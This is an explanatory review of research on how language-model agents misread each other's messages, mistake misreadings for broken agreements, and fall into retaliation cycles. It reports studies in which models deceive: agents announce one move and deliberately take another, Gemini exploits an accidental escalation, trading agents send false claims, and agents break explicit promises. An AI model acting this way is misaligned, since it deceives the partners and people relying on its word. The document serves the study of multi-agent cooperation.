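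A writer can also misdescribe its own plan. Suppose A tells B that it will process batch 2, but its job queue lists batch 3. If A meant to write "3", B's reading differs from what A meant, so it counts as a misreading even though no reader could have done better. If A believed that batch 2 was in the queue, B understood A correctly and A was wrong about its queue. The message and the queue are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires some other record of what A believed.

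### Coordinating without a shared meaning

Two agents can also work together perfectly while using the same signal to mean different things. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Successful Misunderstandings*, using simple learning programs, not language models. In each episode, a sender observed one of two states, red or green, and sent a signal. A receiver, which saw only the signal, opened or closed a switch. Both agents gained a point if the receiver chose the one correct action for that state and lost a point otherwise.

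The sender never saw what the receiver did, and neither agent knew beforehand which action went with which state. Agents played both roles over time. They invented their own signals and came to prefer using them in ways that had earned points.

The experiment consisted of 1,000 runs of 10,000 episodes each. By the end, pairs of agents were earning the maximum reward. To see whether the agents understood each other, the researchers compared the receiver's action with the action the sender would have taken if it had received its own signal. The two actions matched in only 49% of episodes. They nearly always matched in about 40% of runs and almost never matched in another 40%.

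For example, suppose the correct actions are to open the switch for red and close it for green. When A sees red, it sends "x", and B has learned to respond by opening the switch. When B sees green, it also sends "x", and A has learned to respond by closing the switch. Every episode succeeds, even though "x" means red when A sends it and green when B sends it.

The arrangement fails when a third agent joins, because the newcomer receives "x" from both agents and can't respond correctly to both. After another 10,000 episodes with a third agent, the average reward was only 0.80. In groups of three that all played with one another from the start, the agents' actions matched in 98% of episodes, and the average reward returned to 0.99 after a fourth agent joined. Groups of three in which two agents never played together also learned to earn nearly the maximum, but their average reward fell to 0.71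 once all three could play together.

Whether B misread A in these games depends on what A intended. B understood A if A wanted B to do whatever earned the reward, but misread the signal if A meant "close the switch". In that case the misreading helped, because closing the switch would have been wrong. The researchers' test assumes something like the second interpretation, which is debatable because the agents learned to send and to receive separately, and A had learned nothing about switches as a sender.

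Language models start with a shared language, so they are unlikely to reverse the meaning of a common word. Narrower mismatches seem quite possible. One agent might take "half the batches" to mean half by number, while another takes it to mean half by total size. Neither would notice as long as all the batches were the same size. Once a few large ones arrived, each agent could keep the agreement as it understood it and still appear to the other to be cheating.

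### Can a language model mean something?

All of this assumes that A meant something. In 1957, Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of the speaker's intention to affect the audience's state of mind. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that only a speaker's intentions can determine which conventions of a language apply to a given use of an expression, so text produced without such intentions has no meaning. If that is right and A had no such intentions, A meant nothing by "I'll hold off", and B had nothing to misread.

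*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the opposite side. It points out that, on the traditional view, we couldn't even say which words a speaker had produced if the speaker lacked the right intentions.

Researchers can probably study misreading without settling this dispute. They need a standard for what A meant that doesn't depend on B's reading, and A's behaviour can often provide one. If A processes the batch that afternoon, and says when asked that it always planned to, "delay" describes its message better than "refusal", whatever A's inner life is like.

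Even this standard sometimes gives no clear answer. Abbaschian treats the intended meaning as a draw from a probability distribution, which is wide when the speaker is undecided. This is hard to check with people, but with a language model, an experimenter can go back to the moment just after the message, ask "Are you refusing?" many times from that point, and see whether the answers agree. If half are yes and half are no, there may be no fact about whether A meant to refuse.

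Experimenters can avoid the problem by fixing the intention themselves. In its main measurements, *Prospective Interpretation Risk* puts questions with known answers into a fixed template and takes the intended task from the benchmark. The reader then chooses between the intended task, a similar but different task, and "none of these", while a separate run tests how well it carries out the task. This makes the intention clear but leaves out the writer, since no model writes the message. The method can also detect only one specific wrong reading per message, because any other falls under "none of these".

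An experimenter could include the writer by privately instructing A to process the batch after B's run, letting A write its own message, and checking that A then follows the instruction. Abbaschian accepts several kinds of evidence about what a speaker meant, including later corrections, later actions and the speaker's own account. A language model's own account is probably the weakest of these, because a model asked to explain an earlier message may make up a plausible explanation.

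It can also be unclear what the reader took a message to mean. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six language models to detect whether a person sharing something wanted recognition or evaluation. The classifiers recovered the person's intention in all six, but three of the models tended to respond to the surface of the message, for instance by criticising the code of someone who only wanted to show a finished project. These models had in some sense registered what the person meant but didn't act on it. A partner can't see a model's activations, so the reading that matters for cooperation is the one its replies and choices show.

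## How often language models misread each other

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* counts misreadings with a multiple-choice test in which the reader picks the intended task, a similar one or "none of these". The messages were 6,629 factual questions from six public collections. Five language models read every question, giving 33,145 message-reader pairs. Each model took the test six times per question, in separate calls that varied the wording and order of the options.

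If the message was "Which river runs through Vienna?", the intended task might be to name the river, and the similar task to say what kind of thing runs through Vienna. Any choice other than the intended task counted as a misreading. The model answered the question itself in a separate call, without seeing the options, so they could not influence its answer.

All five readers were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen3.6 from Alibaba, Gemma 4 from Google, gpt-oss from OpenAI, Nemotron-3 Nano from Nvidia and Mistral Small 3.2 from Mistral. Each has 20 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Overall they misread 4.4% of the messages, with rates from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron.

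### The effect of option order

Much of Nemotron's error rate came from the test's format. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices by the intended task's position in the list of options.

| Reader | First | Second | Last | All positions | First or second only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
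| Mistral Small | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Nemotron | 3.1 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 10.7 | 3.8 |

Nemotron tended to avoid the last option under all six wordings. When the intended task came last and Nemotron didn't choose it, it nearly always chose the similar task instead. A model that understands a message but avoids the last of three options has not misread the message. Without the probes that listed the intended task last, Mistral has the highest error rate, the worst reader errs 3.8 times as often as the best instead of 6.2 times, and the average over the five readers falls to about 3.1%.

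For short factual questions, 3% is probably a better estimate than 4.4%. At that rate, two agents exchanging 50 messages would average one or two misreadings. If the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of message, some pairs would have none and others many.

### Which readers and which messages

In each of the six collections, the worst reader misread messages 4 to 13 times as often as the best. Without the probes that put the intended task last, that range widens to 1.7 to 14 times. The misreading rate also varied with the messages, averaging 2.5% across readers on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, and 7.9% on GrailQA, which has more complex questions.

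Mistral's result on one collection, Mintaka, is only weak evidence that the readers have different strengths. Mistral had the lowest rate there despite being the second-worst reader overall, but Qwen3.6 is the best reader on all six collections once the last-place probes are removed. The worst reader still varies, with Mistral worst on four collections and Nemotron on two.

To see whether misreadings could be predicted, the researchers trained a small neural network on some of the questions and tested it on others. Before a message went out, the network estimated the risk of a misreading from the message, the original question and the identity of the reader. Given one misread message and one read correctly, it rated the misread one as riskier about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

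A language model that judged each message's ambiguity without knowing the reader scored only 55% at predicting misreadings, so most of the risky messages did not look ambiguous to another model. A network trained to predict wrong answers scored 51%, barely better than chance, so the risky messages weren't simply those about the hardest questions either.

Removing the reader's identity hardly changed how well the network ranked messages for any single reader, which suggests that when one of these models misreads a message, the others are likely to misread it too. The network did become worse at estimating how high the risk was. Its predicted probabilities were off by about 3.2 percentage points on average without the reader's identity and 1.0 point with it, and correcting for each reader's general level of risk removed 93% of that difference. Roughly speaking, readers differ more in how many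 messages they misread than in which ones. Particular combinations of reader and message added only a little, although part of the reader's apparent effect again comes from Nemotron's trouble with the last option.

An agent often won't know which model its partner runs on. The researchers tested whether the partner's past answers reveal this. Random guessing among the five candidate models would be right 20% of the time. A classifier named the right model 22.6% of the time after seeing one answer, 24.9% after five and 29.0% after twenty. It recognised Nemotron 71% of the time but almost never named Gemma. An agent could therefore work with a partner for quite a while and learn little about how the partner interprets messages, at least from its answers to unrelated questions.

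### Whether the same misreading recurs

All five readers ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. Five repetitions of the whole test reproduced every collection's misreading rate to within 0.07 percentage points. If a reader misreads a sentence under these conditions, resending the sentence in the same context is unlikely to help.

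The repetitions are weaker evidence than they appear. They compare rates for whole collections, so they don't directly show that the same messages failed each time, although that is by far the most likely explanation. The temperature setting also accounts for most of the stability. At a higher temperature, a model sometimes picks a less probable token and might read the same sentence differently on two occasions. An agent in a long relationship rarely receives the same prompt twice, because the record of past exchanges keeps growing.

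The prediction experiment is better evidence that misreadings recur, because the network used errors on some questions to predict errors on questions it had never seen. A *persistent misreading* is an error that a reader repeats whenever it receives the same kind of message. In the usual noise model, by contrast, errors occur independently in each round.

A model's settings may affect whether it misreads a message, even when the message and the model stay the same. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, had the model Qwen3.5-27B look up one entry in a table of 1,024 yes-or-no decisions. The message contained the complete table in a compact code, and the model knew which entry it needed. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when allowed up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when allowed up to 32,768 with identical prompts. The three errors can't have come from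 missing information. However, three cases are few, and decoding a table has little in common with interpreting a promise.

### Errors that nobody notices

Misreadings matter more because it is hard to tell from whether an answer is right if the model misread the task. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* reports that 32% of misreadings overall, and 72% of those on FreebaseQA, still led to a passing answer. The opposite case was much more common. In 56.4% of all pairs, the model identified the task correctly but got the answer wrong.

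On FreebaseQA, the answers passed 72% of the time after a misreading and about 76% of the time after a correct reading. On GrailQA, both figures were close to 10%. The small differences are odd, because a model that had really misread a question as asking what kind of thing runs through Vienna should seldom reply "the Danube". One explanation is that the answer check is lenient, since it accepts any reply that mentions the right name. Another is that some models interpreted the question correctly when answering and went wrong only when choosing from the list, as Nemotron often seems to have done. The 32% probably includes many such cases, so it may well overstate how many real misreadings go unnoticed because the answer is correct.

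*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs in which small teams of agents worked on 100 tasks, such as using a shopping site, repairing software and doing office work. The researchers intercepted messages between the agents and withheld, delayed or altered them, removed part of their content, or replaced them with old ones. They called a failure silent if the run continued past the damaged message without rejecting it, and then failed.

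Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 were silent, or 20.7%. The share depended heavily on the type of damage.

| Damage | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the current one | 10.0% |
| Request for work never delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence for the decision never delivered | 0% |
| Message past its deadline | 0% |

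A missing message usually stops the work and somebody notices, but an incomplete one can look normal, so the next agent carries on. In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that was in a valid format but lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run failed because the task also required supporting evidence. Some of the silent failures therefore reflect strict marking and might have done no harm in practice.

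These experiments show how errors can pass unnoticed from one agent to the next, but they do not measure how often agents misread intact messages, because the researchers damaged the messages on purpose. Misreadings of intact messages may be even harder to spot, since nothing in the message is wrong or missing.

The team's layout had a large effect. In the sequential layout, a worker sent its evidence to a verifier, which passed it on to the agent that made the decision. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegated the work, received the evidence and decided. The flat layout was like the sequential one, except that the worker also sent its evidence straight to the decision-maker. Teams with the flat layout completed 53.0% of runs with a damaged message, against 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Switching models helped far less than switching to the flat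 layout.

Part of this advantage came from the experiment's design, because the worker sent the second copy before the researchers damaged the first. When the damage occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, the flat layout had almost no advantage. It also did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of damaged runs with the sequential layout and 16.6% with the flat one. Because the flat layout prevented so many of the obvious failures, silent ones made up about half of those that remained.

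Successful runs could also contain errors. In a smaller test of the flat layout, every run with damaged evidence succeeded, even though an agent accepted faulty evidence in 97.2% of them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in debates between open-weight models about questions in medicine, finance and other fields. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both the successful and the failed debates. A wrong understanding of the problem persisted from round to round in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones.

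Zhou and colleagues also tested a safeguard that checks incoming evidence and fetches it again from the source if something is missing or inconsistent. In one test of the sequential layout, it rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was faulty and none of 18 when the same fault also affected the new deliveries. A persistent misreading would presumably be like the second case, because if B takes "I'll hold off" as a refusal every time, it doesn't help for A to send it again.

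### Agents at work

Agents that work together on longer jobs write longer messages, so they have more to misunderstand. Studies of such teams have so far classified many kinds of breakdown but have not counted misreadings separately. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of teams built with seven software frameworks and attributed 32.3% of the failures to misalignment between agents.

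Only part of that category has much to do with reading. Its largest item, agents acting against their own stated reasoning, made up 13.2% of failures. Agents going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification made up 6.8%, and agents ignoring what another agent had told them made up 1.9%. Going ahead on a wrong assumption is the closer of these two to agent B's situation, although an agent can make a wrong assumption that no message prompted. These figures are shares of failures, so they don't give the chance that any one message goes wrong. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which newer models have long overtaken.

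The problem persisted with stronger models. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each added a feature to the same piece of software and could write to each other at any time. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Some messages were vague, late or inaccurate, some agents broke explicit promises, and some held wrong beliefs about what their partner was planning or had seen. Any of those wrong beliefs could have come from a misread message, a bad message or no message at all.

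*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studied the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on similar work. The agents sent messages early but read them late. Some runs failed even after the two agents had agreed on a correct design, for instance because each left it to the other to merge their changes. This looks very much like a misreading of the conversation they shared, though neither may have said definitely who would do the merge. In one test condition, 61% of runs passed when the agents had named an owner for the disputed code, compared with 29% when they had not.

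Current models may also often write messages that are hard to use. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight recent models on four projects and counted 258 of 480 replies as failures. The failure rate was 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82% for Claude Opus 5, so a generally stronger model isn't necessarily easier to work with. Replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use failed 70% of the time, against 48% for replies without any. An agent that has just done a lot of work may write as if its reader had seen it. These figures describe the writing, however, and a capable reader might still work out what many of the bad replies mean.

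In *AgentWorld* (2026), agents with different roles make things together in a simulated world. Their most common communication failure was repeating known facts or asking questions that had already been answered, which made up 38% of a small sample of 61 failures. An agent that asks for something it has already been told may have misread the earlier message, or may equally have lost track of it.

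The agents in nearly all of these studies shared a goal, and the readers in the most careful measurement only answered questions. None of them stood to gain by breaking an agreement or had reason to suspect a partner of breaking one. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) comes closer to a setting with competing interests. It judged 12.6% of 2,583 emails between trading agents to be misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims, but it did not test how the recipients understood them.

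The rate of about 3% is thus a poor guide to how often agents like A and B misread each other. Stronger models might well read more accurately, but longer messages about promises and shared work give them more chances to go wrong. Three properties of the misreadings are more likely to carry over. The best supported is that misreading depends on the message and the reader, which remains true after correcting for option order. Misreadings also recur, at least at temperature 0 and among similar questions. The least certain property is that they are hard to notice, because the evidence comes from an answer check that may have counted false alarms and from messages that researchers had deliberately damaged.

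## When a misreading looks like bad faith

Suppose B looks in the shared folder at noon and finds the second batch untouched. A had agreed to process half the batches, so B concludes that A has cheated. This is a *perceived breach*, meaning that B believes A has broken the agreement, whether or not A has. B's conclusion assumes that it understood the promise, that it knows what A has done since, and that A could have kept the promise but chose not to, and any of these assumptions could be wrong.

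| Explanation | What may have happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A meant to wait a few hours | A processes the batch in the afternoon |
| Accident | A's job ran on the wrong folder | A's log shows a finished job on other files |
| Incapacity | A tried to open the batch and couldn't | A's log shows failed attempts |
| Deceit | A never intended to process the batch | A commits the whole budget to its own project from the start |

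Most of this evidence is in A's log, which B may not be able to see, so an innocent failure can look to B exactly like bad faith. Van Lange and colleagues give the everyday example of someone who can't answer an email because the local network is down, while the sender may think they are being ignored. Language-model agents can also fail in many ways without bad intent. Pitre and colleagues list agents that misinterpret a tool's output, overlook a special case or don't share evidence with the agents that need it.

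B can wrongly conclude that A broke a promise by reading too much into the promise, for instance by taking "I'll try to finish tonight" as a guarantee, or by misreading a later message such as "I'll hold off". Many misreadings don't suggest a breach at all. If B takes a question about its capacity as an order to process batch 6, it does unnecessary work but has no reason to think that A broke its word. B can also overlook a real breach by mistaking a refusal for a delay.

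### What a perceived breach is worth as evidence

How likely a perceived breach is to be real depends on how often A breaks its word and how often B gets it wrong. Suppose that A breaks 5% of its promises, and that B misjudges 4% of cases in each direction, taking kept promises for broken ones and broken ones for kept. Out of 1,000 promises, A breaks 50, and B notices 48 of them. A keeps the other 950, but B thinks it broke 38 of those. B therefore perceives 86 breaches, of which 48 are real:

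P(broken | looks broken) = (0.05 × 0.96) / (0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.56.

The more reliable A is, the more likely it is that an apparent breach is a misreading. If A breaks only 1% of its promises, the same calculation gives about a 20% chance that a perceived breach is real, even though B judges 96% of cases correctly.

The 4% error rate is close to the raw misreading rate in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, but is probably too high because only some misreadings look like breaches. If a quarter of them do, B's error rate is 1%. A perceived breach is then real 84% of the time if A breaks 5% of its promises, and 50% if A breaks 1%.

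Even a real breach isn't necessarily in bad faith. If half of A's broken promises are due to accidents or incapacity, only 24 of the 86 perceived breaches in the original example (28%) involve cheating.

### Agents that don't do what they announce

The example assumed that A nearly always keeps its word, but in some cases language models break their word most of the time. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, and chose its action after seeing all the announcements.

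In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally. Each player gains by ordering the expensive dish, but they all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 departed from its announcement 96.7% of the time in this game, but only 15.3% of the time in the Weakest Link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced in the Weakest Link game and departed from its announcement 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses.

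Suspicion is reasonable when partners break their word this often. If a partner does so 15.3% of the time and B still misjudges 4% of cases, about 81% of the breaches B perceives are real. If the partner does so 61.9% of the time, over 97% are real. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already described the mismatch in their private plans more than 90% of the time, so accident and inability explain few of these cases.

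Even a planned mismatch between words and actions isn't always cheating. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word in 98.4% of cases in the Diner's Dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Groups of five Llama agents earned 2.99 points each per round, almost the 3 points that full cooperation brings, while groups of five GPT-5.2 agents earned 2. A partner that checked only whether words matched actions would have rated the two models as equally dishonest.

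The models also seemed to differ on whether an announcement was a promise. Llama adjusted its orders to the others' announcements as if they were binding, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, and the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues call this a mismatch in how the models interpret announcements, which would make it partly a misreading of what an announcement commits the sender to. That description is generous to GPT-5.2, which usually planned in advance to do something other than what it announced.

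Honesty could change quickly. Groups of Claude agents all broke their word in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate was between 12% and 28% in later rounds. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although neither had started to cooperate.

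Shi and colleagues warn against treating their figures as estimates for deployed systems. The agents had instructions to maximise their own outcome, and the planning prompt had separate questions about what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Agents that have agreed to share a job might well lie less. Still, the experiment shows that B can't assume cheating is rare, and that a rate measured in one kind of interaction may not apply to another.

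### Accidents between enemies

Models have also treated accidents as deliberate, at least when playing enemies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders declared an intention and chose a move, which could differ from what they had declared. Neither saw the other's choices until the turn was over. The 30 possible moves were ranked from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

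Whenever a leader chose a nuclear-level move, even one that only announced that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. Only that leader learned that the change was an accident, while the opponent just saw the more aggressive move.

Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. Opponents interpreted them as aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Payne supports this with a few quotations but doesn't count how opponents explained each of the 46 accidents.

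The simulation can't show whether an explanation would have helped, because no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended. They were prompted to consider doing so, but some chose to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that it now looked more reckless than it was and decided to use that reputation to secure its gains.

Claude went beyond its declared intention in 60% to 70% of its moves on the middle and upper parts of the escalation ladder, and accidents should have affected no more than about 15% of those moves. An opponent that assumed such an escalation was deliberate would therefore usually have been right, but it should still have allowed for an accident, especially if it had suffered one itself.

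The design probably encouraged suspicion too. Each leader's briefing described a dangerous rival. If an opponent's nuclear-level move went far beyond its declared intention, the program listed it under "significant past deceptions", where it could remain for ten turns or more. A large accident would presumably have gone on the same list, so the model reading the prompt would have seen it labelled as a deception.

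Payne drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that biases distort how leaders interpret their adversaries' intentions. States that mean no harm can spiral into hostility because each mistakes the other's defensive measures for preparations to attack. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be making this mistake and de-escalated, but in another it recognised the spiral and escalated anyway.

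The models sometimes erred in the other direction. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated the severity of its opponents' next moves by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. GPT-5.2 once attributed Claude's habit of exceeding its declared intentions to "poor self-calibration", but Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2 lost that game decisively.

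These were action errors between players whose instructions made them enemies, and they always made a move look more hostile. But B's error is in perception, and B's partner has mostly kept its word.

### Models that see too little malice

Models seem to judge someone they have no quarrel with more charitably than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. Depending on the version, the physician keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The models rated the physician's possible motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Shi compared the ratings with those of human participants in earlier research.

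Google's Gemma 4 rated the intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. Four recent Claude models also gave lower ratings than people when the physician reported the fraud. The gap was wider when respondents explained a similar story about an insurance employee in their own words. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people wrote that the employee wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at colleagues, but at most 1% of Gemma's answers included such a motive.

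Wu and Shi also checked whether Gemma detected malice but avoided mentioning it. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations and found that the signal for malice was about as weak as Gemma's malice ratings. The signals for duty and concern for others were weaker than the corresponding ratings, so Gemma exaggerated the good motives but didn't appear to hide the bad ones. If B works the same way, asking it to be frank about A's motives probably won't reveal a hidden suspicion.

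Adding one sentence that gave the employee a grudge against the colleagues could reverse the pattern. Gemma then named a wish to harm them in 55% to 93% of its answers. An irrelevant sentence of the same length had little effect.

Gemma also judged the employee who kept quiet about the wrongdoing less generously than people did. All of its answers named self-interest, compared with 81% of people's answers. An agent that seems to have left its share of the work to its partner is more like the silent employee than the one who spoke up, so B could easily suspect A of selfishness, though perhaps not of malice.

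Some people tend to assume hostile intent when someone's reasons are unclear, which psychologists call *hostile attribution bias*. Wu and Shi note that clinical research describes this bias in aggressive children and in paranoia. The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire measures it by describing unpleasant incidents and asking respondents why the other person acted that way. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) uses fine-tuned language models to score the answers. Researchers could ask agents similar questions about their partners and score the explanations the same way.

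Between cooperating agents, the charitable tendency would probably be stronger at first, because B's instructions don't describe A as a rival and A has done its share until now. But the effect of the grudge sentence suggests that this could change quickly. A line in B's notes saying that A failed to do its share last week might be enough to make B suspicious, even if that line itself came from a misreading. Cooperating agents may therefore recover more easily from a first misreading than from later ones.

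This is a guess, because it combines stories about people with a simulation of war. To test it directly, researchers could give many agents the message "I'll hold off on the second batch", vary the agents' notes about the partner and whether their instructions mention a rival, and ask each agent why the partner wrote it.

### People who can see what a partner intended

Some of the harm that errors do to cooperation comes from uncertainty about what the partner intended. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, measured this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In two of the three groups, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. One of these groups saw only the partner's resulting action, while the other also saw what the partner had chosen. The third group played without errors. The table gives the share of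 cooperative choices in the last four games.

| Benefit of cooperating to the partner | Errors, only actions visible | Errors, intentions also visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times the cost | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When participants could see intentions, they cooperated about as much as if there had been no errors. When a partner's intention and action differed, participants' next choice matched the intention 82% of the time. But Rand and colleagues estimate that when the benefit was low, about 15% of participants used a strategy that also counted accidental defections against the partner. One possible reason is that they expected a partner who had defected by accident to fear retaliation and defect next.

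Participants who couldn't see their partners' intentions gave them the benefit of the doubt more often when cooperation was worth more. They overlooked a partner's first defection 66% of the time when the benefit of cooperation was high, but 29% of the time when it was low.

The computer guaranteed that the intentions it displayed were real. B has no such display. If A explains what it meant, B can misread or disbelieve that message too.

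B also acts for a research team, which may make it less trusting. Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, had 294 students play 35 rounds of a coin-giving game much like the one Van Lange and colleagues used. Their partner was a tit-for-tat program that they believed was another student. Some students played for themselves, and others represented a university team whose members would share any prize. In half of the groups, the computer took three coins from one player's gift in every fourth round, and only the giver knew.

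These cuts reduced the average gift from 6.15 to 4.96 coins among representatives. Among individuals it fell only from 6.13 to 5.81, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that representatives reacted more strongly overall is borderline (p = 0.058). It is clearer for the rounds just after a cut in the partner's gift, when representatives gave 4.29 coins on average and individuals gave 5.39 (p = 0.017).

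Representatives also rated their partner's intentions as slightly less kind, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not there were cuts. Reinders Folmer and colleagues think this lack of trust is why representatives coped worse with errors, but their estimates suggest it explains only part of the gap. They also collected the ratings only after the game, as Van Lange and colleagues did. An experimenter could test whether language models react the same way by changing only the line in the prompt that tells an agent whether it is acting for itself or for a team.

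## How one misreading leads to retaliation

Once B believes that A has broken the agreement, B chooses its next move, and A has to respond without knowing what prompted B's move. Researchers have not yet traced the full sequence from a language model misreading a message to retaliation between two models. They have tested most of the steps separately, usually by telling a model that its partner had defected or by giving it a partner scripted to defect.

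### One error between two copies of a model

The answers Pal and colleagues collected with the usual payoffs can be used to work out the effect of a single error. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and the table's first three columns of figures show how likely they were to cooperate after the other outcomes.

The last two columns apply the paper's probabilities to two copies of the same model, A and B, and do not appear in the paper itself. In round 2 both cooperate, but B believes that A defected. In round 3, B acts on this belief, while A cooperates because it saw mutual cooperation. Both see every later move correctly. The round counts start from B's first retaliation, and the points are the pair's combined loss compared with steady cooperation.

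| Model | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Average rounds until both cooperate again | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | never | 1 every round |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | never | 1, then 4 every round |

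GPT-4o plays grim trigger, so once B has defected, neither copy ever cooperates again. A more forgiving partner couldn't bring it back either.

Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 take turns retaliating, like two tit-for-tat players. They would cooperate again if both defected at once, but that never happens.

GPT-5 escapes because it is less consistent. After a one-sided defection, the exploited copy always defects. The other cooperates with probability 0.54, which continues the alternation, and otherwise defects too. After that mutual defection, both always cooperate. If x is the average number of rounds until they do, then

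x = 1 + 0.54x + 0.46 × 1,

so x = 1.46/0.46 ≈ 3.2.

With Llama 3.3, there is a 26% chance that B never retaliates, and the table covers the other cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes the longest of the three models that recover. Its copies soon reach mutual defection, and they escape only if both cooperate in the same round, which has a probability of 0.42², or about 18%. If only one cooperates, the other exploits it. On average, the pair loses as much before recovering as two Claude copies lose in 26 rounds of alternating retaliation, so a pair that recovers can still do worse than one that doesn't.

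These averages are rough because they depend on 50 answers per situation. Varying just Gemini's 0.42 across its confidence interval gives recovery times from about 6 to 18 rounds.

These results also depend on the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, Llama's answers matched grim trigger, so two copies would never recover. GPT-5 cooperated more often after it alone had defected, in 43 of 50 trials, up from 27. By the same calculation, this lengthens its recovery to about 8 rounds, because cooperating after a defection doesn't help when the partner is about to retaliate anyway.

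The results change again when the models see two past rounds instead of one. Two Gemini copies would almost never recover, because Gemini stopped cooperating after mutual defection unless the round before that had been mutual cooperation. Llama would keep cooperating after the apparent defection 76% of the time, and otherwise the pair would be cooperating again within two rounds. When GPT-5 had exploited its partner and the partner had exploited it in the next round, GPT-5 cooperated in 46 of 50 trials, as if the retaliation were deserved.

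A one-sentence instruction can have as large an effect. When told to "Think about fair outcomes", Gemini cooperated in 48 of 50 trials in which only its partner had defected, but Claude still cooperated in none. The instruction "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally.

These five models exchanged no messages, and newer models have since replaced them. Pal and colleagues also had them play each other for ten rounds, but those games never tested retaliation because only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round of games whose length it knew.

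### Newer models that can write to each other

In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues used a similar method with more recent models and let them exchange messages. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise and what to write, saw the other's message, and then chose its next move.

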